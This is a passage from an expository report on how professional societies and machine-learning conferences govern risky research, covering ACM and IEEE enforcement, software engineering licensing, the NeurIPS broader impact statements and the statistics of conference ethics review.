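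For a while IEEE built on this example. In 1978 it founded a Member Conduct Committee to discipline members and to support those who got into trouble for following the code. One of the first people it helped was Virginia Edgerton, an information scientist whom New York City had dismissed in 1977 after she warned that adding a new system to the computer used for police dispatching might slow emergency responses.

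Later attempts to extend this support did not last. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*, IEEE opened an ethics hotline in 1996 that offered advice and referred members who needed support to the committee, but soon closed the hotline. In 1998 a former IEEE president proposed a service to resolve ethical conflicts, but IEEE did not approve it.

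IEEE has since combined its ethics and conduct committees. According to IEEE's *Committee Vision and Mission*, the combined committee's tasks include recommending policies and educational programmes and considering disciplinary proceedings. The committee's rules forbid it to invite complaints or advise individuals. A worried engineer can still quote the code to a manager, but IEEE no longer offers the kind of personal help Edgerton received.

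### Who can complain, and what happens next

Both societies can punish members who break their codes. Under ACM's procedures in 2022, individuals can complain about any member of ACM or its special interest groups, and should normally do so within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of the ethics committee first decides whether the complaint is within scope and has enough substance. ACM may then offer the member a way to put things right, or begin an inquiry, which it tries to finish within six months.

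Penalties range from a letter of admonishment, counselling or community service to a ban from conferences, a ban from publishing with ACM, and expulsion. A member who rejects the chair's recommendation can get a hearing before the council. The council decides whether a violation is more likely than not, and at least three quarters of all its members must vote for any penalty (12 votes with 16 members). If the member agrees, three randomly chosen council members can hear the case instead, and two votes are then enough. The member can appeal to the president.

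These rules are a poor fit for dangerous research. A method for committing fraud might do no damage until years after publication, long past the 180-day deadline, although the chair may accept late complaints. ACM can also decline a case in which another organisation has "a more substantial interest", which could describe almost any project at a university or company. The procedure doesn't cover researchers who have never joined ACM. Wolf reports that in June 2023 the committee began exploring, with a budget of $5,000, how the code might apply to non-members. The committee finished updating the enforcement policy in March 2024.

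IEEE allows more time to report a violation. The Institute (2021), its magazine for members, announced that the limit would rise from two years to five and that a separate Conduct Review Committee would handle the reports. Anyone with personal knowledge of a violation can report it, whether it concerns a member, a non-member or staff. IEEE (2022) lists expulsion, suspension, loss of a membership grade and censure as penalties in its bylaws. Milder cases can end in some form of education, according to IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee*.

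### What the societies punish

ACM publishes detailed figures on one part of its enforcement, complaints about publications. Its *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* lists 376 complaints for fiscal years 2017 to 2025. The annual number rose from 15 in 2017 to 82 in 2025. ACM dismissed 95 complaints without an investigation because they were out of scope or lacked evidence, and 98 were still open. It resolved the other 183 in an average of nearly eight months and found a violation in 115 of them.

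Almost all of the recent complaints concern honesty and credit. Of the 82 in fiscal 2025, 62 were about authorship, including plagiarism, and 14 were about peer review. Three alleged falsified research or other research misconduct, two alleged coercion or harassment, and one alleged a conflict of interest. ACM's table has no category for research that endangers people.

ACM's penalties can be severe. It barred one person from all its publications and events for 25 years, and another for ten, after finding that conference organisers had added citations of their own work to other people's papers. The scheme affected more than 100 papers. ACM also banned someone for five years for repeatedly submitting, as their own work, papers they had reviewed for other conferences. A ban of this length can seriously damage a computing academic's career, so ACM can clearly punish people when it has evidence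 and a rule that covers what they did.

These figures leave out complaints under the code of ethics, which the Committee on Professional Ethics handles separately. In early 2023, an ACM committee on disclosure estimated in Communications of the ACM that there were five to ten of these complaints a year, of which two to five were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. Complaints about harassment at ACM events were more common, at 10 to 15 a year. These are rough estimates, and the same article's figure of about 100 publication complaints a year is more than twice the average in ACM's own table.

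ACM investigates at most about one code complaint a year for every 20,000 members. The rate is probably this low because few people know about the procedure or think it worth using, though members might also be behaving very well. ACM has also put few resources into the procedure. Wolf's report shows no budget for investigating complaints in the year to June 2024, although the committee's 21 volunteers held dozens of meetings about them.

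ACM keeps the cases as confidential as it can, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them concerned dangerous research. The disclosure committee wanted to reveal more, arguing that people would be more willing to come forward if they could see that ACM acted. ACM's lawyers warned that the risk of defamation claims was "significant". Their concern was reasonable, since a society that names an offender could face a lawsuit that costs far more than the investigation did. But confidentiality also limits deterrence, because a penalty can deter only the people who hear about it.

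IEEE discloses more about individual cases than ACM does. It does not seem to publish an annual count like ACM's, but its board sometimes announces a sanction to all members. In IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* (2023), for instance, the board reported suspending a senior member for five years under the part of the code that forbids harassment. Three other such notices are public, and none of the four cites dangerous research. Either society may have confidential cases, but no public one shows a member being penalised for exposing people to danger or for publishing a harmful result.

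### The dispute over licensing

Expulsion would matter more if programmers needed a licence to work, and in the 1990s it seemed they might. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society began working together in 1993 to establish software engineering as a profession. They produced a joint code of ethics for software engineers and started to define what a qualified engineer should know. In 1998 Texas became the first American state to license software engineers.

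The two societies then disagreed about licensing software engineers. ACM's council decided in 1999 that licensing was premature and would not make software safer or more reliable, and in 2000 ACM withdrew from the joint committee. Its advisers argued that a licence would give the public false confidence, because nobody had yet identified a body of knowledge that would ensure safe software if engineers mastered it. They also objected to the general engineering examination that applicants had to pass, which covered subjects such as thermodynamics that most programmers never study or use.

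Supporters replied that other branches of engineering had set minimum standards without waiting for perfect knowledge. Software was already controlling medical equipment and aircraft, and the public had no easy way to tell a competent developer from an incompetent one. The Computer Society continued without ACM, and IEEE's American branch and the national society of licensed engineers joined the effort. Ten state licensing boards asked for a specialist examination in software engineering, and the national council that runs engineering examinations first offered one in 2013.

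By 2018 the council had held the licensing examination five times, for a total of only 81 candidates, and it ended the examination after a final sitting in April 2019. ACM's opposition cannot have been the main reason for the low turnout, since the examination went ahead without its support. Most states exempt engineers from licensing if they work for a company on its own products, as most software developers do. Few employers or customers asked for the licence, so candidates had little to gain from months of study.

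ACM's doubts about the examination were serious, and its decision against licensing gave up a chance to gain more power over the occupation, which self-interested professions rarely do. The decision still looks like a failure of resolve to anyone who thinks a profession should accept legal responsibility for its work. But licensing would have done little about risky research. Engineering licences cover people who offer services to the public, and a university or company researcher can usually run an experiment and publish the results without one.

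## What did the NeurIPS impact statements achieve?

Under ACM's code, members should consider how their work will affect everyone concerned, but nobody checks whether a researcher has done so before publishing. In March 2018, twelve researchers from ACM's Future of Computing Academy proposed that peer reviewers do this check. NeurIPS adopted a weaker form of the idea in 2020, when it required every paper to include a broader impact statement on the work's possible good and bad consequences for society. It dropped the requirement a year later. Because the statements are public, researchers have been able to study what authors do when a conference tells them to write about harm.

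### The 2018 proposal

In *It's Time to Do Something*, a republication of the proposal, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained that computer scientists constantly advertised the benefits of their work and almost never mentioned its harms. They compared this to doctors writing about a treatment's benefits and ignoring its side effects.

They wanted reviewers to require a discussion of all reasonable impacts, good and bad, backed by evidence. As a starting point for deciding what was reasonable, they suggested that a paper should address any relevant harm that had received significant press coverage. Under this test, the student whose program imitates voices would have to discuss telephone fraud once newspapers had reported on it. The test is easy to apply, but it would miss dangers too new for the press to have covered.

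Under the proposal, reviewers would reject a paper that misrepresented its impact. In one invented example, a paper predicts illness from people's social media posts and describes the benefits of early diagnosis, but does not mention privacy or discrimination by insurers. A paper could still be published if it openly stated that the work would do more harm than good. But Hecht and colleagues thought researchers who kept choosing harmful projects should find it as hard to get or keep a job as plagiarists do. They also wanted grant reviewers to be very critical of such projects, since taxpayers should not have to fund research that hurts them.

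In Quartz's *Computer scientists will enforce rules for AI ethics*, Brent Hecht, the lead author, said he expected that researchers who had to admit to negative impacts "over and over again" would eventually make different decisions. He thus hoped that a rule about what researchers wrote in their papers would change which projects they chose and, because careers depend on publications, the direction of the field.

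### Objections to the proposal

Many critics doubted that researchers could foresee the effects of their work. According to Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018), the proposal started a long, combative argument on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where one commenter wrote that "Engineers are not philosophers". Zhedong Zheng, a doctoral student, told Axios that bad people could always misuse new technologies and that researchers could not control them. He worked on tracking people across different cameras, which could help a paranoid government watch its citizens or help a mother find a lost child in an amusement park.

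Hecht and colleagues had expected this objection. They replied that authors already make predictions whenever they claim a benefit, and that many harms are easy to foresee. For example, it had been obvious for years that self-driving vehicles could put drivers out of work. The first reply is a good argument against one-sided papers, although a conference could also fix this by telling authors to leave out unsupported claims of benefit.

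The second reply works much better for applied research than for general methods. Shevlane's thesis on how the AI field controls the spread of risky research, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, gives the example of backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training. A 1986 paper introduced it, but its importance became clear only after others had combined it with new techniques and far more computing power. An impact statement in 1986 could hardly have predicted today's chatbots. Shevlane argues that most NeurIPS papers contribute to applications in a similarly indirect way, so looking at a single paper is often the wrong way to think about AI's effects on society.

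Another objection, quoted on the blog downes.ca, was that asking researchers to predict the uses of early-stage work restricts their academic freedom. The blogger agreed that AI researchers should not make these judgements, but mainly because the blogger thought they knew too little about ethics, and preferred to leave the task to their institutions, funders and research ethics boards. However, such boards mostly consider the people a study involves and rarely look at what others may later do with the results.

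Academic freedom is a weak objection to disclosure alone, since an author who has to add a paragraph can still publish anything. It is a much stronger objection to the proposed career penalty, because scholars are not really free to choose their topics if a hiring committee may turn them down for choosing ones it dislikes. Bender (2024), in a presentation on ethics review, cites a paper on software that analyses legal texts, in which Tsarapatsanis and Aletras hold that academic freedom is one value among several and that ethical decisions about research should weigh it against the others. Requiring authors to disclose harms, without a power to ban papers or punish authors, seems a reasonable way to do that.

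Hecht and colleagues also foresaw that some authors would copy stock phrases from paper to paper. They discouraged this, but thought even stock phrases would be better than silence.

### The 2020 requirement

Shevlane interviewed an organiser of NeurIPS 2020, whom he calls Taylor. The 2019 conference had accepted several papers that caused an outcry on Twitter after publication, including one on generating a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice. The outgoing organisers told their successors to deal with the problem. A colleague then sent the new programme chairs the 2018 proposal, which, Taylor said, "made a lot of sense to us". The chairs introduced the impact statement together with ethics review, in which specialists examined papers that reviewers had flagged.

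In its call for papers, NeurIPS asked authors to describe the "ethical aspects and future societal consequences" of their work, including both positive and negative outcomes. The statement went at the end of the paper and did not count towards the page limit. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) describes the official guidance as limited. NeurIPS linked to the 2018 proposal, two unofficial guides and one earlier paper with a similar passage. Authors whose work was very theoretical or general could write that the discussion was not applicable, and NeurIPS gave them a sentence to use: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence".

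The organisers were vague on purpose. Taylor told Shevlane that they expected a range of responses in the first year, which would serve as precedents and make the task easier for later authors. This was a sensible way to begin an experiment, but it could work only if the experiment continued.

Authors also had trouble working out how much the statement mattered. NeurIPS promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but it asked reviewers to check whether authors had addressed broader impact adequately, and it reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. In *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Hullman (2020) noted that a candid statement might alert a reviewer to a danger they would otherwise have missed. The reviewer could then flag the paper, so an author who knew about such a danger was slightly safer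 not mentioning it.

Shevlane describes an opposing incentive, which is that a good statement could help save a paper that had raised concerns. Both incentives could exist. If the danger is obvious, the authors should expect the paper to be flagged and have good reason to show that they have thought about the danger. If only the authors can see it, they gain nothing by mentioning it, even though disclosure would then be most useful to everyone else.

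The chairs enforced the requirement lightly. About 9 percent of submissions had no impact section, and the chairs rejected none of them for that reason, although they required one in the final version of accepted papers. Ethics reviewers examined only 13 papers. NeurIPS had adopted the disclosure part of the 2018 proposal without the rejections or career penalties, so the 2020 requirement is weak evidence about how the full proposal would have worked.

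### What authors wrote

For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and recorded each paper's subject and its authors' employers and countries. The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The shortest consisted of the words "Not applicable".

To find out how many authors had effectively opted out, the researchers counted every statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the other 361. They classified 185 statements, or 10 percent of the total, as opt-outs, although 45 of these were borderline. The rate varied widely by field, as these figures for four of the ten fields show.

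| Field | Papers | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All fields | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Three quarters of the theorists wrote an impact statement even though NeurIPS allowed them not to. This is some evidence of goodwill, or at least of concern about how reviewers would react if they left it out.

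Employers made less difference to the opt-out rate, which was 11 percent for papers written entirely by academics, 7 percent for papers written entirely by company researchers, and 9 percent for collaborations. The company figure rests on only eight opt-outs among 122 papers, so the gap could be due to chance. Company researchers did not appear more reluctant to write a statement, but opt-out rates do not measure how frank the statements were. Papers whose authors all worked in the United States had longer statements than those from China, at 182 words against 135, perhaps partly because the US-based authors found it easier to write in English.

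Ashurst and colleagues compared benefits and harms by counting words. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times in the average statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms of "strength" appeared about twice as often as synonyms of "limitation", and a fifth of the statements contained no synonym of "negative". The researchers acknowledge that the method is crude. It misses benefits described without the listed words, such as a claim that a technique could be useful in hospitals, so the true imbalance may be larger.

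Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 randomly chosen statements and sorted passages into themes, stopping when further statements added little new. The most common theme was efficiency, in 30 percent of statements, followed by bias and fairness in 24 percent, robustness and reliability in 21 percent, and privacy in 19 percent. Only 10 percent discussed the environment, while jobs and the media, including fake news, each came up in about 6 percent.

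Efficiency came first, although it is usually a technical merit of a method rather than an effect on society. Some authors explained that a faster method would save energy or make research affordable for smaller groups, but others presented efficiency as good without saying why. Some statements described only a contribution to the research field. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that authors may have confused the requirement with the impact sections of grant applications, which exist largely to show that a project will be useful.

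The best statements were specific. Mate and colleagues had developed an algorithm that could plan the work of community health workers across thousands of cases. They warned that it might encourage health services to replace visits with automated calls or texts, eliminating some of those workers' jobs. They also noted that a worker's data entry mistake could cause a wrong recommendation. A health agency could use both warnings when deciding whether and how to adopt the algorithm.

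Other authors copied the sentence from NeurIPS about having no foreseeable consequence and gave no reason. Between these extremes, some statements described benefits at length and ended with a brief caveat. One group closed by warning that people might apply any reinforcement learning method, in which a program learns from rewards, to military activities, and added, "Our work is no exception". The warning is true, but it includes nothing specific to the group's method.

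The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model that was a forerunner of ChatGPT. It covered misuse, bias and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions. The paper won a best paper award, so a long discussion of harm did not prevent it from being honored. Although this was the most impressive statement of 2020, it is weak evidence that the requirement worked, because OpenAI had already held back its previous model, GPT-2, over worries about misuse and might well have written much of the statement without a rule.

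### How much effort authors made

The text of an impact statement does not show how much thought went into it, so Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed researchers directly for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*. They advertised the anonymous online survey on social media and in research groups' channels. Of the 50 respondents, 37 had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year.

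Most of those who had submitted finished their statement in under two hours, and almost half in under one. Thirty-one of the 37 wrote it without help from outside their team. More than three quarters believed the statement played no part in the decision on their paper, and almost 90 percent found it unclear how reviewers would judge it. Sixteen of them were still confident that theirs was adequate.

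Survey respondents' attitudes toward the statements varied widely. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels", and another complained of a new burden on overworked researchers. Others valued the exercise because it made them think about the consequences of their research. When asked what would have helped, 92 percent chose examples of good statements.

The survey had 37 self-selected respondents, from a conference with more than 9,000 submissions. People with strong opinions were probably more likely to respond, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The reported times are still plausible, because most statements were short and authors had little to gain from improving them.

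Shevlane interviewed an academic he calls Khal, who works on general algorithms for neural networks. Khal said that colleagues would claim that a better training method might reduce carbon emissions. In Khal's view, they had seen the point on social media and assumed that reviewers expected it, without weighing the costs and benefits. Authors mainly want reviewers to accept their papers, so they have good reason to write something that nobody will dispute.

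This pressure changed the ethics statement of a paper submitted to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The researchers had connected their work to artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of what people can, and warned that such a system might escape human control. A reviewer said that the statement lacked nuance and asked for one about the ethical implications of this particular paper. The researchers deleted the warning and wrote that they could not foresee any negative social impact. The reviewer's request was reasonable, since the experiments involved only simulated robots, but the new statement was blander and left out a concern the researchers had apparently held.

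### From a separate section to a checklist

In 2021, new NeurIPS programme chairs reviewed the requirement, drawing on an author survey, a workshop, similar efforts elsewhere and discussions with researchers. Ashurst and colleagues quote their conclusion that authors wanted "more guidance" on how to do research responsibly and "more flexibility" in how they discussed it. The chairs stopped requiring a separate section and introduced a paper checklist, with questions that authors answer when they submit.

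The checklist covered reproducibility, research ethics and social impact. The impact question was whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects of their work, with examples such as disinformation, surveillance, the energy used to train huge models, and unfairness to disadvantaged groups. NeurIPS also encouraged authors to propose ways to reduce harm. This was better guidance than in 2020, and the focus on negative effects gave authors less room to advertise their work. But NeurIPS now only encouraged the discussion, and authors could leave it out without risking rejection.

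NeurIPS also changed the page limit. In 2020 the statement didn't count toward it, so authors could write as much as they liked. In 2021 they got one more page for the main text, which they could use for anything, so discussing harm left less room for content such as experiments. Ashurst and colleagues saw merit in both arrangements, since putting the statement after the end of a paper can make ethics look like an afterthought.

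In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues measured how often papers discussed societal impact once doing so was optional. They wrote a program that searched the accepted papers and their appendices for phrases such as "societal impact", and found a discussion in 768 of 2,334 papers (33 percent). In 2020, about 90 percent of accepted papers had included a statement that did more than opt out.

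The true figure for 2021 may be somewhat higher, because the program could not find discussions that used other words. The researchers read 12 of the papers it had passed over and found no discussion of social impact, but 12 is a small sample. If a fifth of the papers it passed over had discussed impact, a sample of 12 would still have contained none about one time in 15. Even then, the share for 2021 would have been only about 46 percent.

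This drop suggests that one year of compulsory statements did not create a habit for most authors, and it is probably the best evidence on the question. The page limit cannot fully explain the drop, because authors could still discuss impact in an appendix, as 29 percent of those who discussed it did. Some authors were also new and had never written a statement for NeurIPS. A third of the papers still discussed impact when it was optional, but there is no comparable count from 2019 to show how many would have done so without the earlier requirement.

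Liu and colleagues then read 231 of the 2021 statements, chosen at random. Although NeurIPS had asked about negative effects, 36 percent discussed positive ones, usually alongside the negative. Fourteen percent raised the possibility of malicious users, and 18 percent warned about using the method in settings it was not designed for. Only 26 statements (11 percent) proposed a way to reduce a harm, and the authors had carried one out in only five (2 percent).

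Many authors left responsibility for the risks to someone else. Some told practitioners to take care, without explaining how, and others left the problem to future research. One group admitted that its algorithm could help someone identify and discriminate against minorities, then wrote that it "should be ensured" that nobody could use it for harmful purposes. Many also argued that their paper shared the risks of its subfield and added no new ones. This may be true of almost every paper, but a subfield's risks can still grow a great deal through small additions.

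Shevlane reports that other conferences had their own rules by April 2022. ICLR encouraged authors to include an ethics statement, and ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, expected them to identify and address any risks of their work. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, strongly encouraged a discussion and asked its reviewers to give credit for depth. The main conferences on language processing asked for some kind of impact statement. CVPR's rule gave authors the strongest incentive to write a thoughtful discussion, because reviewers could credit them for it.

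### Did writing make researchers think?

Supporters of impact statements mainly hope that writing them will make researchers reflect and, over time, choose better projects. This was still the aim after NeurIPS dropped the separate section. In early 2022, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR and two partners brought conference organisers together to discuss how to make such reflection a habit, according to CIFAR's *What steps can organizers of AI conferences take to encourage reflection* (2022). Sceptics expect authors to learn to produce a harmless paragraph and think no further about it. Prunkl and colleagues, writing before anyone had studied the full set of statements, thought either outcome was possible.

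They saw an opportunity in the requirement, because researchers understand the limits of their own methods better than outsiders do and can warn about them early. But they feared that authors would treat ethics as a formality to complete after the research was done. They pointed to an earlier experiment in which a British research funder asked nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their proposed projects. Few of the applicants considered environmental effects and none considered future effects on society. Most listed minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they felt "out of their depth". These scientists were writing before their projects began, so asking earlier does not solve the problem by itself. The applicants who considered wider risks had brought in specialists from other disciplines, which few of the NeurIPS authors in the survey did.

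The evidence from NeurIPS partly supports both sides. Mate and colleagues could not have written their statement without considering how a health service would use the algorithm, and several survey respondents found the process worthwhile. But most authors spent only an hour or two on the statement, after finishing the paper, and had no reward for doing it well. Once the discussion became optional, most papers left it out. The requirement seems to have prompted reflection mainly in a minority of authors, some of whom were probably interested already.

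The sceptics' prediction that statements would become more ritualistic over time is harder to judge, because statements were compulsory for only one year. Much of the writing was formulaic from the start, partly because NeurIPS had supplied wording for authors to use. Over a longer trial, the statements might have become more formulaic as authors copied earlier papers, or improved as good examples accumulated and reviewers learned what to ask for. Ashurst and colleagues reasonably concluded that one year with so little guidance was not enough to judge the idea's potential. NeurIPS dropped the requirement before the precedents Taylor had hoped for could do much good.

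The statements were useful as a record of which dangers machine-learning researchers recognised in 2020 and which they mostly overlooked, whether or not writing the statements made those researchers more thoughtful. Many were familiar with privacy and bias, but few mentioned jobs or misinformation. Someone planning a course or a research programme could use that information, even if many of the statements were poor.

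These studies can all detect changes in wording, the lowest of the four levels. The five papers from 2021 whose authors had already acted to reduce a harm might be changes of method, but one of them, for example, addressed the environmental harm of training large models by proposing a more efficient algorithm, which its authors had good technical reasons to develop anyway. None of the studies followed authors to their next project, so they cannot show whether repeated disclosure affects the choice of topic, as Hecht hoped it would.

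Researchers can also start to think about harm without being required to. In a 2018 paper on a computer vision algorithm, Joseph Redmon, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, urged researchers to consider the harm their work might do. He told Axios he decided to write the passage after a member of the military approached him at a conference, excited about using the algorithm to analyse drone footage.

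## Which papers does ethics review at AI conferences catch?

Authors write their own impact statements, so they can leave out whatever they prefer not to discuss. In the same year that it introduced these statements, NeurIPS also introduced an ethics review, in which specialists other than the authors judge the work. But these specialists see only the papers that someone sends them, so the review depends heavily on who notices a problem first.

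### From a flag to a decision

Ethics review usually starts when an ordinary reviewer, whose main job is to judge the science, flags a paper. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes how reviewers who were worried about a paper ticked a box on the review form and chose from a list of concerns, such as privacy or legal compliance. Area chairs could also flag papers. An algorithm then assigned each flagged paper to two ethics reviewers with suitable expertise, from a pool of 105.

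The ethics reviewers joined the discussion of the paper, and authors could reply to them. Often the reviewers recommended only that the authors discuss a problem in the text. Sometimes they asked for more, such as another experiment, a different dataset or limits on who could obtain the code. The programme chairs and ethics chairs took over the few serious cases. The chairs could reject a paper or accept it conditionally, meaning NeurIPS would publish it only if the authors made specified changes.

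Liu and colleagues point out that no one checked whether authors had followed the recommendations unless the paper was conditionally accepted. Authors also saw their scientific reviews and scores before the ethics reviews arrived, so those who expected rejection had little reason to respond.

The procedure is much the same today. NeurIPS (2026) asked ethics reviewers to take up to five papers each, mostly between 6 and 20 July, with an emergency period until 13 August. The reviewers advise the programme committee and cannot reject papers themselves, but in extreme cases the programme chairs can reject one regardless of its scientific quality. Under NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), ethics reviewers' main task was to "validate or disprove" the concern that the original reviewer had raised.

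NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and it normally makes an ethics review public only if the paper is accepted and its authors agree. This protects authors from accusations that may be baseless, but it hides most of the evidence about which papers ethics review catches. The ethics reviews of 215 papers rejected in 2021 are not public.

### What the code of ethics added

NeurIPS drafted a provisional code of ethics in 2022 and adopted a code in April 2023. Reviewers already used ethics guidelines, but the code gave them a minimum standard for every paper. They could now flag noncompliance with the code as a separate concern, and did so for 53 papers in the first year.

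NeurIPS's current ethics rules are most definite about how researchers treat people and data. Researchers must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage and follow their institution's procedures for research on human participants. Anyone who builds a dataset about real people should ask for their consent or explain why that was impossible. Researchers should stop using datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them.

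The code is less definite about the consequences of research. It bars work meant to make weapons more lethal and the circulation of research that facilitates illegal activity, but it has few other outright bans. Mostly, researchers should "consider" whether their technology could injure people, create security weaknesses or help someone commit fraud. They should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, and if they find a security flaw in a system, they should follow the owner's disclosure procedures. The student who built the voice imitator would know from the code to ask the people in her recordings for consent, but she would have to decide for herself what safeguards were enough.

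### The results by year

NeurIPS has published figures for its first four years of ethics review. The totals for 2022 and 2023 include a separate track for papers about datasets.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Share | Outcomes on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | No figure | No figure | 7 conditional acceptances, 4 rejections |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 8 conditional acceptances, 1 rejection |
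| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% | 4 recommendations to reject or accept conditionally |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | No figure |

The procedure for ethics review changed after 2020, which may partly explain why review seems much more lenient since then. In 2020, the 22 ethics reviewers saw only the 13 flagged papers that had strong scientific reviews, according to the chairs' account quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). Some authors with conditional acceptances had to rewrite their impact statements, and others had to make changes such as removing a problematic dataset.

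In 2021 NeurIPS sent flagged papers to ethics reviewers regardless of scientific quality, and most of these papers would have been rejected anyway. A fairer comparison counts only papers that were otherwise good enough to publish. In 2020 the chairs rejected or imposed conditions on 11 of 13 such papers. In 2021 they did so for 9 of about 43, counting the 16 percent of flagged papers that were accepted (about 42) and the one rejected on ethical grounds. Ethics review therefore became more lenient, but by much less than it appears from the raw numbers. The chairs rejected that one paper partly because they thought the authors could not make the necessary changes before the final version was due.

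The 2022 figures are less certain. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reported 500 flagged papers. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) gave the total as 474 and called its statistics preliminary. All four papers in the table were about datasets, and the ethics chairs left the final decision on them to the chairs of the datasets track.

Between 2022 and 2023, the share of dataset papers that reviewers flagged fell from 25 to 11 percent. NeurIPS interpreted this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That may be true, but reviewers may also have raised fewer false alarms. Of the 81 dataset papers that Luccioni and colleagues counted as flagged in 2022, 50 had no apparent ethical issue.

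NeurIPS does not appear to have published ethics review figures for 2024, 2025 or 2026. The programme chairs' account of the 2025 conference covers submissions, acceptances and negligent reviewers, but has no such figures. More recent information is available for ICLR, which makes all its reviews public. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of flagged ICLR submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Part of this increase must come from the conference's growth, and more flags do not necessarily lead to more consequences. In 2023, ICLR's programme chairs went through 190 flagged papers, and the conference accepted five papers conditionally.

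### Would another committee have flagged the same papers?

In 2021, NeurIPS ran an experiment on the consistency of peer review, including which papers were flagged for ethics review. The programme chairs chose 10 percent of submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees, without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for the 882 papers still under review when authors received their first reviews. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both.

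| | Second committee flagged it | Second committee did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged it | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

If the committees had flagged papers at random, they would both have flagged about 0.6 of the same papers (23 × 22 / 882). They actually shared five times as many, so the flags were not pure chance. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other flagged it only about 13 percent of the time.

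The committees did agree on 843 of the 882 papers, or 95.58 percent. This sounds impressive, but nearly all of these were papers that neither committee flagged. Committees flagging at random at the same rates would have agreed on 95.03 percent. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

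kappa = (0.9558 − 0.9503) / (1 − 0.9503) ≈ 0.11

This figure is very low. The same calculation gives about 0.35 for the committees' decisions to accept or reject papers, which researchers already complain are a lottery. The figure for flags is imprecise because it rests on few papers. If the committees had flagged two papers in common, it would have been 0.07, and if they had flagged four, 0.16. But any of these values would mean that whether a paper gets an ethics review depends largely on who happens to read it.

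Reviewers of the same paper rarely agreed either. Only eight of the 9,122 submissions in 2021 had a flag from more than one reviewer. Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 ICLR papers and found that usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern.

The ethics reviewers were more consistent. Based on percentages from Bengio and colleagues for papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw an ethical issue in about 39 percent, neither did in 35 percent, and they disagreed on the remaining 26 percent. That gives a kappa of about 0.49. It is not strictly comparable with the figure for flags, because somebody had already selected these papers, but it suggests that specialists can agree fairly well once a paper reaches them. They disagreed more often, in roughly 35 percent of cases, about whether authors had adequately acknowledged a problem.

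Some disagreement is normal. Prunkl and colleagues note that IRBs also vary widely in their decisions, even though their task is much narrower. The weaker part of the NeurIPS procedure is the first step, in which people without special training decide which papers the specialists see.

### False alarms and missed papers

In 2021 some reviewers flagged papers simply because they disliked them, for example because the authors presented their results poorly. Others reported plagiarism, which the review form wrongly listed as a matter for ethics review. The next year, reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without choosing any category of concern. The organisers checked them all by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103.

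False alarms waste specialists' time, but they are much easier to count than the papers that reviewers should have flagged and did not. Late in the 2021 process, the programme chairs searched the submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for words related to surveillance and to generating faces or voices. They found papers with ethical problems that no reviewer had flagged, though they did not say how many. This search would probably have found the student's paper on imitating voices, even if all her reviewers had considered only the sound quality.

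The organisers searched for keywords again in 2022, and Bengio and colleagues recommended doing so systematically and earlier in the process. This improvement takes little effort, since a program can check 20,000 papers as consistently as 200. But a keyword search finds only dangers that somebody has already thought to list.

### ACL's standing committee

NeurIPS's ethics chairs change from year to year, with some overlap. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a society for research on language processing, has a permanent ethics committee in addition to ethics chairs for each conference. The committee writes guidelines and coordinates with the conference chairs, who run the reviews. Under ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, the committee's three co-chairs serve for five years and its six other members for three, with the society's three regions evenly represented. The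 committee was still active in March 2026, according to ACL's *2026Q1 Reports* (2026).

ACL also sorts the flags before it calls in a specialist, and many need no further attention. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complain in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that in most cases reviewers leave the justification blank or enter something like "None". Other reviewers flag a paper only because it lacks an optional ethics section.

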